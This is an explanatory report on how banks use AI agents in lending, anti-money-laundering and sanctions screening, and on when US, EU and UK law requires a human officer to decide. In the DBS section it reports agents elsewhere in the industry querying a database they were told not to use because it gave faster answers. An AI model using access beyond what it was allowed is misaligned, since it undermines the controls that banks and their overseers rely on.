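# AI Agents in Credit, Anti-Money-Laundering and Sanctions Work: What Agents Prepare and What Officers Decide

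## What do these agents do, and what is left to the officer?

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. Its tools can include database searches, document readers, case-management systems and payment systems, so an agent can change records and move money as well as write text. Banks are using or testing agents in lending, anti-money-laundering (AML) work and sanctions screening. Work in each area involves gathering and organising a lot of information, and ends in a decision with legal consequences.

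The work has three parts. Triage is sorting and ranking applications, alerts or screening hits by how much attention they need. Assembly is gathering the evidence for a case and drafting the file, memo or report. Disposition is the decision that ends the case, such as to approve, decline, close, report, block or release. Usually the agent handles triage and assembly, and disposition is left to a named officer, meaning an identified person who has delegated authority to make that decision and is responsible for it. This division is less clear in practice than on paper because the officer sees mostly what the agent has put in the file, so banks and supervisors have to define it carefully.

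### How an agent differs from older bank software

Banks had automated a good deal of this work before language models arrived. A statistical model uses a fixed set of facts about a borrower to calculate a credit score, which represents the likelihood of repayment. A rules engine applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as sending applications from firms less than a year old to manual review. Neither chooses its next step. A chatbot is more flexible, but it only produces text in response to a prompt, and a person has to do whatever comes next.

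*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) lists what an agent adds to older software: it interprets a goal and breaks it into tasks, calls external tools and data, keeps track of its state between steps, and revises its plan partly on its own. An agent can also use the older software. For example, an agent working on a loan may fetch a credit score and run an eligibility rule.

What an agent can do depends heavily on how a bank sets it up. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, therefore uses the deployment as its unit of analysis. A deployment is one agent as a bank runs it, with its model version, tools, credentials, data and controls. An agent with read-only access in a test environment poses quite different risks from the same product with live credentials, and a vendor's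 description is not enough to tell which of the two a bank has.

Banks oversee scores and similar tools through model-risk management (MRM). The bank keeps an inventory of its models, and each model's developer documents its purpose and data. A validation team that did not build the model tests its logic and results. Someone with authority then approves it for a stated use, and the bank monitors whether its predictions still hold as customers and markets change. This process suits credit scores because validators can compare predicted defaults with actual ones. It suits agents less well because an agent's output may be a five-page memo, its steps vary from case to case, and an outside supplier may change the underlying model. Hsu and colleagues note that the US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI outside the scope of their April 2026 guidance on model risk.

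### Three cases from start to disposition

These cases are invented and simplified, and banks differ in how they divide the work.

A bakery asks its bank for $150,000 to buy ovens. The owner fills in an online form and uploads accounts and bank statements. A rules engine checks that the firm and the amount fall within the bank's lending policy, and a scoring model produces a credit score. The agent then triages the application, sorting it into a queue based on whether it is complete and how unusual it looks. Next, it assembles the file. It retrieves the credit-bureau report, extracts figures from the accounts, compares the turnover with the deposits on the bank statements, and drafts a credit memo, perhaps with a proposed rate and term. If the turnover and deposits don't match, a loan officer calls the owner and might learn that the bakery takes some payments through a second bank.

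The credit approver, an employee to whom the bank has given a lending limit, makes the final decision. An approver with a limit of $250,000 may approve, decline or change this loan; a request above the limit goes to someone more senior or to a committee. Ordinary software then books the loan or sends a refusal letter, and credit law regulates what the letter says. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar agent that pulls credit data, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each write to the bank's systems.

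Some lending decisions don't go through a human approver, and this was true before banks used agents. Several banks use older kinds of AI model to approve or decline credit, particularly for cards and car loans, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

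In the AML case, a shop owner deposits $9,500 in cash four times in eight days. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so deposits just under that amount may be structuring, an attempt to avoid the report. The bank's transaction-monitoring system, usually a rules engine or a statistical model, raises an alert. The agent ranks it against the day's other alerts (triage). It then retrieves the account history, the customer's profile and any earlier alerts, drafts a narrative of what happened, and recommends closing or escalating the alert (assembly).

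An analyst may close the alert, perhaps because the deposits match the shop's normal takings, and then nobody more senior sees it. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so this outcome is much more common than escalation. If the analyst escalates the alert, an investigator completes the file, and a senior officer decides whether to send a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report of suspected crime, to the country's financial intelligence unit. In a US bank, the senior officer is typically the BSA officer, whom the board appoints to run compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering statute. In a UK bank, it is the nominated officer, who receives internal reports of suspicion from staff and decides which to pass to the National Crime Agency. The nominated officer usually also holds the title of money laundering reporting officer (MLRO).

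Hsu and colleagues give a hypothetical example of the limits on an agent that works such alerts. The agent may read case data, query transactions, draft a narrative and recommend a disposition. It may not close a case, file a report, notify the customer, freeze an account or contact a third party, and an analyst approves every disposition. The example covers only retail alerts for structuring and for the rapid movement of funds, and excludes terrorist financing, trade-based laundering and sanctions evasion.

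In the sanctions case, a furniture importer sends €40,000 to a supplier, and the bank's screening software finds that the supplier's director has nearly the same name as a person on a sanctions list. The software holds the payment before any agent or officer acts. The agent ranks the hit by how close the match is and how urgent the payment is (triage). It then compares dates of birth, nationalities and addresses, looks up who owns the supplier, and drafts a note that sets the two identities side by side (assembly).

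An analyst can often release the payment when the details plainly differ, for example when the listed man is thirty years older than the director. If doubt remains, the file goes to the sanctions officer, who is responsible for the bank's compliance with sanctions. The officer decides whether the director is the listed person (a true match), and so whether the bank may release the payment or must stop it. Wrongly releasing a payment is the worse mistake, because money that has reached a sanctioned party is usually gone, while a needless delay annoys a customer and may cost a sale. Hsu and colleagues include the triage of screening alerts among fifty-two candidate uses of agents in finance, but they give no worked example.

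### Four levels of delegated authority

The agents in these cases all stop before the disposition, but a bank could have them stop earlier or later. Han distinguishes four levels of authority and shows what each would mean in several lines of business. The levels for credit and AML are as follows.

| Level | Credit origination | Compliance and AML |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieve credit data | Retrieve evidence |
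| Recommend | Recommend terms | Recommend a disposition |
| Act with approval | Issue approved terms | Close or escalate |
| Act autonomously | Approve, deny or price | Monitor and act |

Han's table has no row for sanctions. By analogy, an agent in sanctions work would retrieve identity data, recommend release or blocking, carry out whichever the officer approves, or do either on its own.

The bakery agent works at the "recommend" level, where the approver still has to enter a decision and set the terms. If the bank moved it up to "act with approval", the approver would only need to agree by pressing a button, and the agent would issue the terms. The decision would still formally be the officer's. At the top level, no officer sees the individual application.

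Han is interested in the evidence that a bank must keep. An agent that only summarises an applicant's file leaves the lending decision to a human reviewer. If the bank authorises the same agent to refuse the loan, the agent's records must allow people to explain, audit and review the refusal later, even if the underlying model is identical. The scale grades what a bank has authorised, but an officer who agrees with everything the agent proposes may move it to a different level without anyone authorising the change. Hsu and colleagues use a five-tier scale that grades autonomy by what happens in practice.

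### What banks have deployed

DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets, uses agents to write first drafts of credit memos for corporate borrowers. The bank says these memos and related work can take up to 40% of a relationship manager's time, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. After a pilot with 150 employees, DBS began in August 2026 to extend the system to about 1,500 relationship managers and credit risk managers. The agents perform more than 70 tasks, drawing on annual reports, industry research and internal records. DBS aims to cut the time spent by at least 30%.

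The draft must be reviewed before it can be approved. In Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*, Nimish Panchmatia, the bank's chief data and transformation officer, explains that the relationship manager questions the system through a chat interface and asks it to justify its conclusions and produce evidence. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, told The Business Times that the credit manager then reviews the draft and makes the final decision. This is the "recommend" level in Han's terms.

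DBS also caps the number of steps in any chain of agents and applies checks between stages. Panchmatia worries that an agent will take the easiest path to a result, whether or not the bank allows it. In his example, an agent can query two databases and is told to use only one for a given task, but uses both because the answer comes faster. He said that such cases had occurred elsewhere in the industry but not at DBS. For argument's sake, he put the pace of innovation in what agents can do at "5x" and in the means of controlling them at "1x", and he wants that gap closed before the bank allows autonomy. These accounts all rest on DBS's own statements, and none includes a figure for how often its bankers overturn a draft.

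The FSB describes a smaller lending tool at a medium-sized regional bank, which calls it an "AI Approver Assistant". It extracts data from the documents of small and medium-sized businesses, drafts the credit narrative and flags risks. The time for a preliminary credit proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes. Credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material, and in every test case the system matched manual review at finding inconsistencies and possible signs of fraud. Its accuracy in extracting financial data was "over 80%". If accuracy is close to 80%, an approver who never checks the original accounts will rely on a fair number of wrong figures. The FSB calls the tool generative AI, not an agent, but the division of labour is the same.

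The FSB's case study of a large international bank describes a different arrangement, in which an agent proposes rules for detecting fraud. The bank already monitored more than 80 million signals a day from transactions, payments and digital banking, and its staff built the agent in three months. The agent runs continuously, assesses the severity of suspicious patterns and proposes rules to intercept them. The fraud analytics team reviews and approves every new rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. According to the FSB, it helped reduce fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. That comparison cannot separate the agent's effect from other changes at the bank or among fraudsters.

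A credit approver decides one loan at a time, but a fraud analyst who approves a rule decides in advance how the bank will treat every payment that fits it. A poor rule may affect many customers before anyone looks at a single case.

### How common agents are

The most useful recent figures come from a survey by the UK's central bank and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey with its detailed questions on agents, as DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports. Among those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The firms could report more than one kind of use:

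| Use of agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% |
| Actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

These are percentages of firms, including insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and 2% of 105 is about two firms. They don't measure how many loans or alerts pass through an agent. The most common agents were for coding and general office productivity, so a firm can count among the 80% without using agents in credit work. The figure closest to disposition is much lower. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes, initiating payments or executing trades.

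The survey's categories also match Han's levels only loosely. Decision support covers "assist" and "recommend", and conditional autonomy is close to "act with approval". Acting within predefined rules is harder to place. If nobody approves each action, the agent is acting autonomously within narrow limits, and the 2% understates how many firms let some agent act without a person.

Other surveys are hard to reconcile with the British one. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, found in a June report that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. A global survey summarised in the law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* found that more than half of firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% were beyond the pilot stage. The firm suspects that most of that 21% are fintech companies.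 Differences in who answered may explain some of this, but the gap between 93% and 2% more likely comes from the word "autonomy", which can cover anything from updating a case note to refusing a loan. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) similarly advises readers to treat claims of AI adoption sceptically, because the industry has no clear definition of what it is counting.

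## When must a person decide on credit?

Few financial firms plan to let agents approve customer outcomes, but the law would often allow it. No US federal statute requires a person to make a lending decision. EU law bans fully automated refusals of individuals, with three exceptions. The UK relaxed its version of the EU rule in February 2026 and now permits most automated lending decisions if the lender provides certain safeguards. All three places have detailed rules on what lenders must tell an applicant after a decision, and an agent can cause a bank to breach them even if it only drafts.

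International guidance doesn't require a human decision either. The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the practices are voluntary and recommend human supervision in proportion to the risk, complexity and autonomy of each use of AI.

### United States: accurate reasons, but no required reviewer

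The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Regulation B, written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets the detailed rules, including the notice a lender must send after adverse action. Adverse action usually means a refusal, but it also covers worsening the terms of an existing account. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant the outcome. A notice of refusal must either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. If the applicant asks for the reasons within 60 days of the notice, the lender must provide them within 30 days of the request.

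The lender has to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. It can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. Businesses with revenue of $1 million or less get nearly the same protection as consumers, but the lender may tell them of a refusal orally and may explain their right to reasons when they apply. A larger business gets an answer within a reasonable time, and written reasons only if it requests them in writing.

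The official commentary on the regulation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But the letter must include every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. The regulation sets no maximum, though more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

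Many lenders combine a score with human judgment, and the source of the reasons then depends on which stage ended the application:

| What ended the application | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The credit score alone | The factors in the scoring system |
| An automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy | That factor |
| A person's judgment, after the application passed the scoring stage | The factors that the person reviewed, even if the score covered them too |
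| A person's judgment, after a borderline score | Both the score and the person's review |

The first two rows describe refusals that may involve no human, and the commentary treats them as ordinary. Federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person review their application, though some states have begun to add their own rules on automated decisions.

Regulation B recognises statistically sound credit scoring systems and classes every other way of evaluating an applicant as a "judgmental system". A language model that assesses a file in prose probably fails the statistical test, which would make it a judgmental system. In such a system, the reasons given for a refusal must relate to what the person making the decision actually reviewed. If an agent refuses a loan on its own, there is no such person, and the regulation's commentary doesn't cover that case. The safest reading is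 that the bank must disclose the factors that actually led the agent to refuse, assuming it can identify them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that relies on outside information, such as a credit-bureau report, to disclose that it did so. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Under the CFPB commentary, neither disclosure replaces the ECOA reasons. A bank that refuses someone because of unpaid debts must give that as the reason, not merely state that it obtained a credit report. An agent could easily mistake the bureau's key factors for the ECOA reasons, because they are already in the file and read like reasons for refusal.

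### What the CFPB withdrew and what it changed

Two CFPB circulars dealt directly with AI refusals until 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew them along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Under Circular 2022-03, a lender could not excuse a failure to give reasons for a refusal by saying that its algorithm was too complex for it to identify them. Under Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2024), a lender using AI could not pick reasons from the checklist on the agency's sample forms if none of them fitted.

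The regulation that the withdrawn circulars interpreted is still in force, and a lender that reads the commentary on accurate reasons will reach much the same answers. But the withdrawal removed an explicit federal statement about AI, and some lenders may infer that the agency is less likely to pursue them over a vague letter.

The CFPB also amended Regulation B in a final rule of 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The rule removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and put new limits on special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders design for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the notice of refusal.

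The first change still matters to a bank that uses agents. Under the effects test, a lender could be liable for a practice that disadvantaged a protected group even if nobody intended it, for example if an agent recommended refusing Black applicants more often than similar white ones. The CFPB now reads ECOA's words "on the basis of" as excluding liability for unintended effects (KPMG, 2026), though deliberate discrimination remains illegal. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that the courts may not accept this reading, so a bank that stopped testing its agents for unequal outcomes would take both a legal and an ethical risk.

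A second rule, which revised the data that lenders must collect on small-business applications, doesn't require a human decision-maker either. It took effect on 30 June 2026, and the CFPB set the compliance date at 1 January 2028.

### One refusal with two different reasons

Suppose the owner of the bakery that asked for $150,000 to buy ovens is a sole proprietor with annual revenue of $600,000. The application passes the scoring stage. The agent then assembles the file and drafts a memo that recommends "decline".

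The agent has calculated that the bakery would spend 56% of its available monthly cash on loan payments, above the bank's 50% ceiling. That is $5,600 out of $10,000: $2,400 for the new loan, $800 for an existing equipment loan, and $2,400 for a $1,200 van loan payment that the agent counted twice because it appears in both the accounts and the credit report. The agent also drafts a refusal letter, with "excessive obligations in relation to income" as the reason.

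The credit approver spots the duplicate. The correct total is $4,400, or 44%, which is within the bank's policy. She refuses the loan anyway, because one café chain buys more than half of the bakery's bread and the chain's contract ends in June. She clicks "decline", and the bank's software sends the letter that the agent drafted.

In the bank's records, the agent and the approver agree, but the letter breaches Regulation B. This application passed the score and failed on the approver's judgment, so the reasons in the letter have to come from what she reviewed. She had considered the reason it gives and rejected it. An accurate letter would give something like "dependence on one customer". With the wrong reason, the owner might spend a year paying off the van, apply again and get the same refusal, when a second large customer would have helped him more.

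Suppose the approver misses the duplicate and refuses the loan because of the 56%. The letter then accurately gives the reason for her decision, even though the decision was based on a mistake. The owner knows what he owes, so he may notice the mistake and object. If the approver only glances at the recommendation and clicks to accept it, it's hard to say what she reviewed.

A bank can reduce the first problem by having the approver enter her own reasons before she sees the draft letter, and then generating the letter from those reasons. This takes her a minute or two per refusal. It won't help much if she copies the reasons from the agent's memo.

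### How well language models handle credit files

The van loan error is invented, but errors like it are likely. The "AI Approver Assistant" that the FSB described got up to a fifth of the financial data wrong, and it isn't clear whether those errors affected important figures, such as loan payments, or trivial ones. The FSB also doesn't report how many cases were tested or how often the tool changed approvers' decisions.

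Hong Kong has tested similar tools in a "sandbox" run by its banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), where banks could try generative AI under supervision. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) covers the first round, in which 10 banks tested 15 uses, including credit risk management. Users judged over 70% of the AI-generated credit assessments valuable for reference, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*, and 86% of users rated the system favourably. Approvers gave the FSB's tool almost the same rating, so the two ratings may describe one system, and it would be unwise to count them as independent evidence.

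"Valuable for reference" is also a fairly easy standard to meet. An approver may find a memo useful because it gathers the accounts, the credit report and the industry background, even if she disagrees with its conclusion. The bank needs to know whether the reason stated in a refusal letter is the true one, and user ratings don't measure that.

Han tested whether credit systems decide consistently. In an experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine model refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold and turn a refusal into an approval. The decision therefore depended on which version of the model the lender was running, and the change also makes the earlier refusal hard to reproduce. In another of Han's studies, on real credit applications, a system gave perfectly repeatable answers but could no longer tell one case from another.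 A bank that checked only for repeatability would have passed it. Such a system could still write a specific-sounding reason for each applicant, and Han warns that a plausible explanation may not reflect the process that produced the decision.

### European Union: when a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may fully automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant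 reach a human, give their side of the case and contest the decision.

The contract exception is the most useful to lenders and the most disputed. European data protection authorities read "necessary" strictly, so a lender that could reasonably have people make the decisions may not qualify. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a lender could rely on the exception even when a person could have made the decision.

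Article 22 protects individuals, so it covers a sole trader like the bakery's owner but generally not a company.

A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made it much less certain that a bank can avoid Article 22 altogether by having an officer confirm each refusal. The case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions.

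The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. It read the word "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost every case. The judges also worried that if only the bank's final step counted, an applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no "decision", or from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked.

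The same reasoning can apply to an agent that recommends "decline". The agent evaluates an individual's finances automatically, and a refusal clearly has a significant effect, so the answer depends on how strongly the officer draws on the recommendation. If officers refuse nearly everyone the agent recommends refusing, and rarely look beyond its memo, the recommendation is probably the decision in the court's sense. The bank would then need one of the three exceptions, even though an officer's name is on every file.

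A bank with passive officers falls under Article 22 whether or not the court's reasoning in SCHUFA applies to it. The bank's situation does differ from SCHUFA's. It uses the agent, employs the officer and has to answer to the applicant for both, so the gap that worried the court doesn't arise. But under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, a refusal already counts as fully automated if the human's part is only a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

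The bank's better argument is that the memo comes with evidence, which a loan officer can check against the accounts. An officer can do little with a score, which is a single number, except accept it or ignore it. Officers may also agree with an agent 98% of the time because the agent is usually right. The court didn't set a percentage at which a lender "draws strongly" on a score, so a high rate of agreement shouldn't settle the matter by itself. But the bank would need some evidence that its officers check the evidence in the memo, and experiments on loan reviewers give reason to doubt that they always do.

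### What an EU applicant can find out

The court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit bureau (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because the bureau's automated assessment found her creditworthiness insufficient. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every computing step would be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation. The bureau might meet this requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the bureau claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

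In the bakery case, removing one van payment would have brought the figure down to 44%, within the bank's policy, and changed the agent's result, but it would not have changed the approver's decision. Telling the owner that the van payment made the difference would therefore mislead him, even if it described the agent perfectly.

Consumers have an additional right under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for an explanation, express a view, and have the lender review the assessment and the decision. The word "involves" extends this right to cases where an agent prepares the file and a human decides. The lender has this duty even if it can show that its officers are diligent. The directive doesn't cover business loans, so the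 baker couldn't use it for his ovens.

### The AI Act and credit

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores. Systems that detect fraud are exempt. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit systems.

The Act exempts some systems from the high-risk class if they perform narrow procedural tasks or prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to any system that profiles individuals, which includes evaluating a person's economic situation from their data. An agent that only names and files an applicant's documents could therefore be exempt, while one that writes "the applicant is unlikely to be able to repay" is almost certainly high-risk, even if an officer makes the final decision.

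Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A separate article requires the bank to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Neither article requires a person to decide each application. If the GDPR allowed a bank to automate its lending decisions, the bank could comply with both articles by having trained staff monitor the system and step in when necessary.

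### United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026. A lender now has to fit an automated decision into one of the three EU exceptions only if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. It can automate most other lending decisions, but it must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

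These safeguards apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". The Act only partly defines that phrase, but ministers can add detail through regulations. When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, a lender must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling. A lender would probably struggle to show meaningful involvement if an officer confirmed a refusal after reading little more than an agent's assessment of the applicant. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind UK courts, but they may take account of it, and this part of the Act supports a similar approach.

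Under the UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, reviewers should weigh the recommendation, all the available data and other relevant factors. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The approver who found the duplicated van loan and refused for a different reason would easily meet this standard, but a colleague who approves the agent's recommendations in batches would not. The FSB's list of common misconceptions about AI includes the belief that human involvement guarantees effective oversight.

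A UK lender that isn't sure about its own approvers can simply treat refusals as automated, tell applicants so, and have someone other than the original approver handle challenges. For small, routine loans, this may protect applicants better than an approver who has 30 seconds for each file.

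## When must a person decide on money-laundering suspicions?

When a bank reports a customer for suspected money laundering, it must keep the report secret. Unlike a business or consumer refused a loan, who can usually find out why, the customer can't learn of the report and point out that an agent misread the account. The law relies instead on duties it places on the bank and its officers.

Those duties differ in how far they require a human decision. In the US, the duty to report falls on the bank, and a regulator has let one bank file some reports without human investigation. UK law requires the nominated officer to consider each suspicion that staff pass on. From July 2027, EU law will require human intervention when a bank uses AI to turn a customer away, but not when it uses AI to report a customer. None of the three jurisdictions expressly requires a person to look at every alert.

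| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Analyst, under the bank's own procedures; no fixed deadline | Staff who suspect laundering must tell the nominated officer as soon as practicable |
| Investigation | Investigator, within a reasonable time | Nominated officer, with help from staff |
| Decision to report | BSA officer, another senior person or a committee; $5,000 minimum | Nominated officer; no minimum |
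| Filing | 30 calendar days from detection, or 60 without a suspect | As soon as practicable |
| Ending the relationship | The bank decides; no deadline | The bank decides, but may need consent to pay out the balance |

### From alert to report in the United States

The alert on the shop owner who deposited $9,500 in cash four times in eight days has no legal effect of its own. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) writes the manual that US bank examiners follow. The manual's chapter on suspicious activity, in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, says a bank should have procedures for evaluating alerts, enough trained staff, and a clear route from detection to a final decision.

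If an analyst escalates the alert, the investigator has to apply the federal SAR rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR). A bank must report transactions totaling $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that someone is disguising its origin, or that the customer is trying to avoid a reporting requirement. It must also report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, if it has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation.

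The shop owner's deposits total $38,000, so the question is whether he kept each one below $10,000 on purpose. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, and the banking agencies explained in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that deposits near the threshold aren't enough on their own to require a report. If the shop has always taken in about $9,500 every two days, the bank may have nothing to report. But if the owner used to deposit $19,000 every four days and began splitting it after a teller mentioned the $10,000 form, the bank probably does have something to report. An agent can quickly find that change in the account history. Even if its summary omits the teller's note of the conversation, the bank still has the note and probably still has "reason to suspect".

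The investigator's findings normally go to an individual or committee that the manual calls a final decision maker. The SAR rule itself doesn't specify who decides.

The deadline for filing a report runs from when the bank first detects facts that may justify one. According to the FFIEC, this period begins once the bank has done an appropriate review and determined that the activity is suspicious, not when the alert is generated. If the crime is continuing, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

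Agents make that date harder to determine. Suppose an agent finishes a memo on 2 March that describes the deposits as "consistent with structuring", and an investigator first opens it on 20 March and agrees. The bank has until 19 April to file if the investigator's judgment counts as the detection, but only until 1 April if the memo already gave the bank reason to suspect. The manual's wording supports the later date, but a bank that leaves finished memos in a queue for weeks needlessly risks filing late.

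The rules require much less when a bank decides not to report. The manual still tells banks to record their reasons, but a notice at the top refers examiners to the October 2025 answers, under which a bank needn't document the decision. If a bank does document it, FinCEN considers a short statement enough in most cases. This spares analysts a lot of routine writing, but a bank could close thousands of alerts on an agent's recommendation and keep little record of why. It would then struggle to find out how often the agent was wrong.

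The October answers also state that a bank does not have to review a customer again after filing a SAR, contrary to a common belief. It may rely on its ordinary monitoring if its controls are reasonably designed to catch suspicious activity.

### Reports that nobody investigates

US regulators had accepted some automatic reporting before banks had language-model agents. In 2019 a bank asked the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, whether software could write reports of suspected structuring, including the narratives, and file them directly from alerts. In *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), the OCC agreed that its rules allowed this, on conditions that the bank had largely proposed.

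The process covered only structuring alerts on US consumer customers. An investigator had to take over if the customer had an earlier SAR, if there was any other kind of alert, or if the account had sent or received wires involving high-risk countries around the same time. A new alert within 90 days of filing, or a request from law enforcement, also triggered a manual investigation. The bank would check a sample of filed reports by hand and amend any that were inadequate. The process would not cover the shop owner's deposits if he made them into a business account.

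The OCC based its reasoning on the wording of the SAR rule. The size and timing of cash deposits can give a bank reason to suspect structuring without much further inquiry. A transaction that is merely out of character needs more judgment, because the rule requires a report only if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts".

The OCC did not speak for FinCEN, which has its own SAR rule and the final word on the law that protects banks from lawsuits over their reports. But the October 2025 answers don't conflict with the OCC's letter, as a footnote in them makes clear. Regulators have also been relaxed about banks relying on automated detection. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Christina Cornell-Pape, acting AML chief at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), told bankers they needn't look by hand for structuring that their automated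 system hasn't flagged.

The OCC's letter allows software to report a customer without a person's involvement, but it doesn't address letting software clear a customer, which is where an agent would save a bank the most work. The letter is a weak precedent for closing alerts automatically because a wrongly closed alert may never come to light, while an unnecessary report wastes some police time and puts an innocent person's details in a government database.

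Wider changes to US rules on AML programmes may give banks more freedom. FinCEN proposed them on 7 April 2026, and they would take effect 12 months after a final rule, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity. The OCC, the FDIC and the credit-union regulator made a parallel proposal, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described these as proposals in late October. Under them, banks would direct resources towards higher-risk customers, and supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. One wrongly closed alert would then matter less to a supervisor, but a fault that led an agent to wrongly close 5,000 alerts of the same kind could well count as systemic.

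### The UK's nominated officer and the consent process

Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff must report internally if they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that someone is laundering money. The courts require only a "more than fanciful" possibility for suspicion, though a vague feeling of unease isn't enough.

The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 then place a separate duty on the nominated officer, who must consider the internal report in the light of other information available to the bank and decide whether there are grounds for suspicion. If there are, the officer must report to the National Crime Agency (NCA). An agent may gather that information and draft the report. Letting the agent decide whether there are grounds for suspicion would be hard to reconcile with the regulations, which give that task to the officer.

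But this duty starts only when someone makes an internal report. If an agent closes an alert before any employee sees it, nothing reaches the nominated officer. The Act applies to a person who receives information in the course of business, and it doesn't specify how it applies when only software has read the file. A court might still find that the bank had reasonable grounds for suspicion. A cautious bank would therefore have the nominated officer approve the rules for closing alerts and examine a sample of closed alerts.

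Even after filing a report, a bank can commit a laundering offence by moving funds it suspects are criminal. If a British shop owner asked to send £30,000 of suspect cash abroad, the bank's nominated officer could ask the NCA for consent, which the agency calls a "defence against money laundering". The bank must hold the payment in the meantime. The NCA has seven working days to refuse, starting on the working day after the request, and if it doesn't reply, the bank may go ahead. If it refuses, the bank must wait another 31 calendar days, and a court can extend that wait by up to 186 days.

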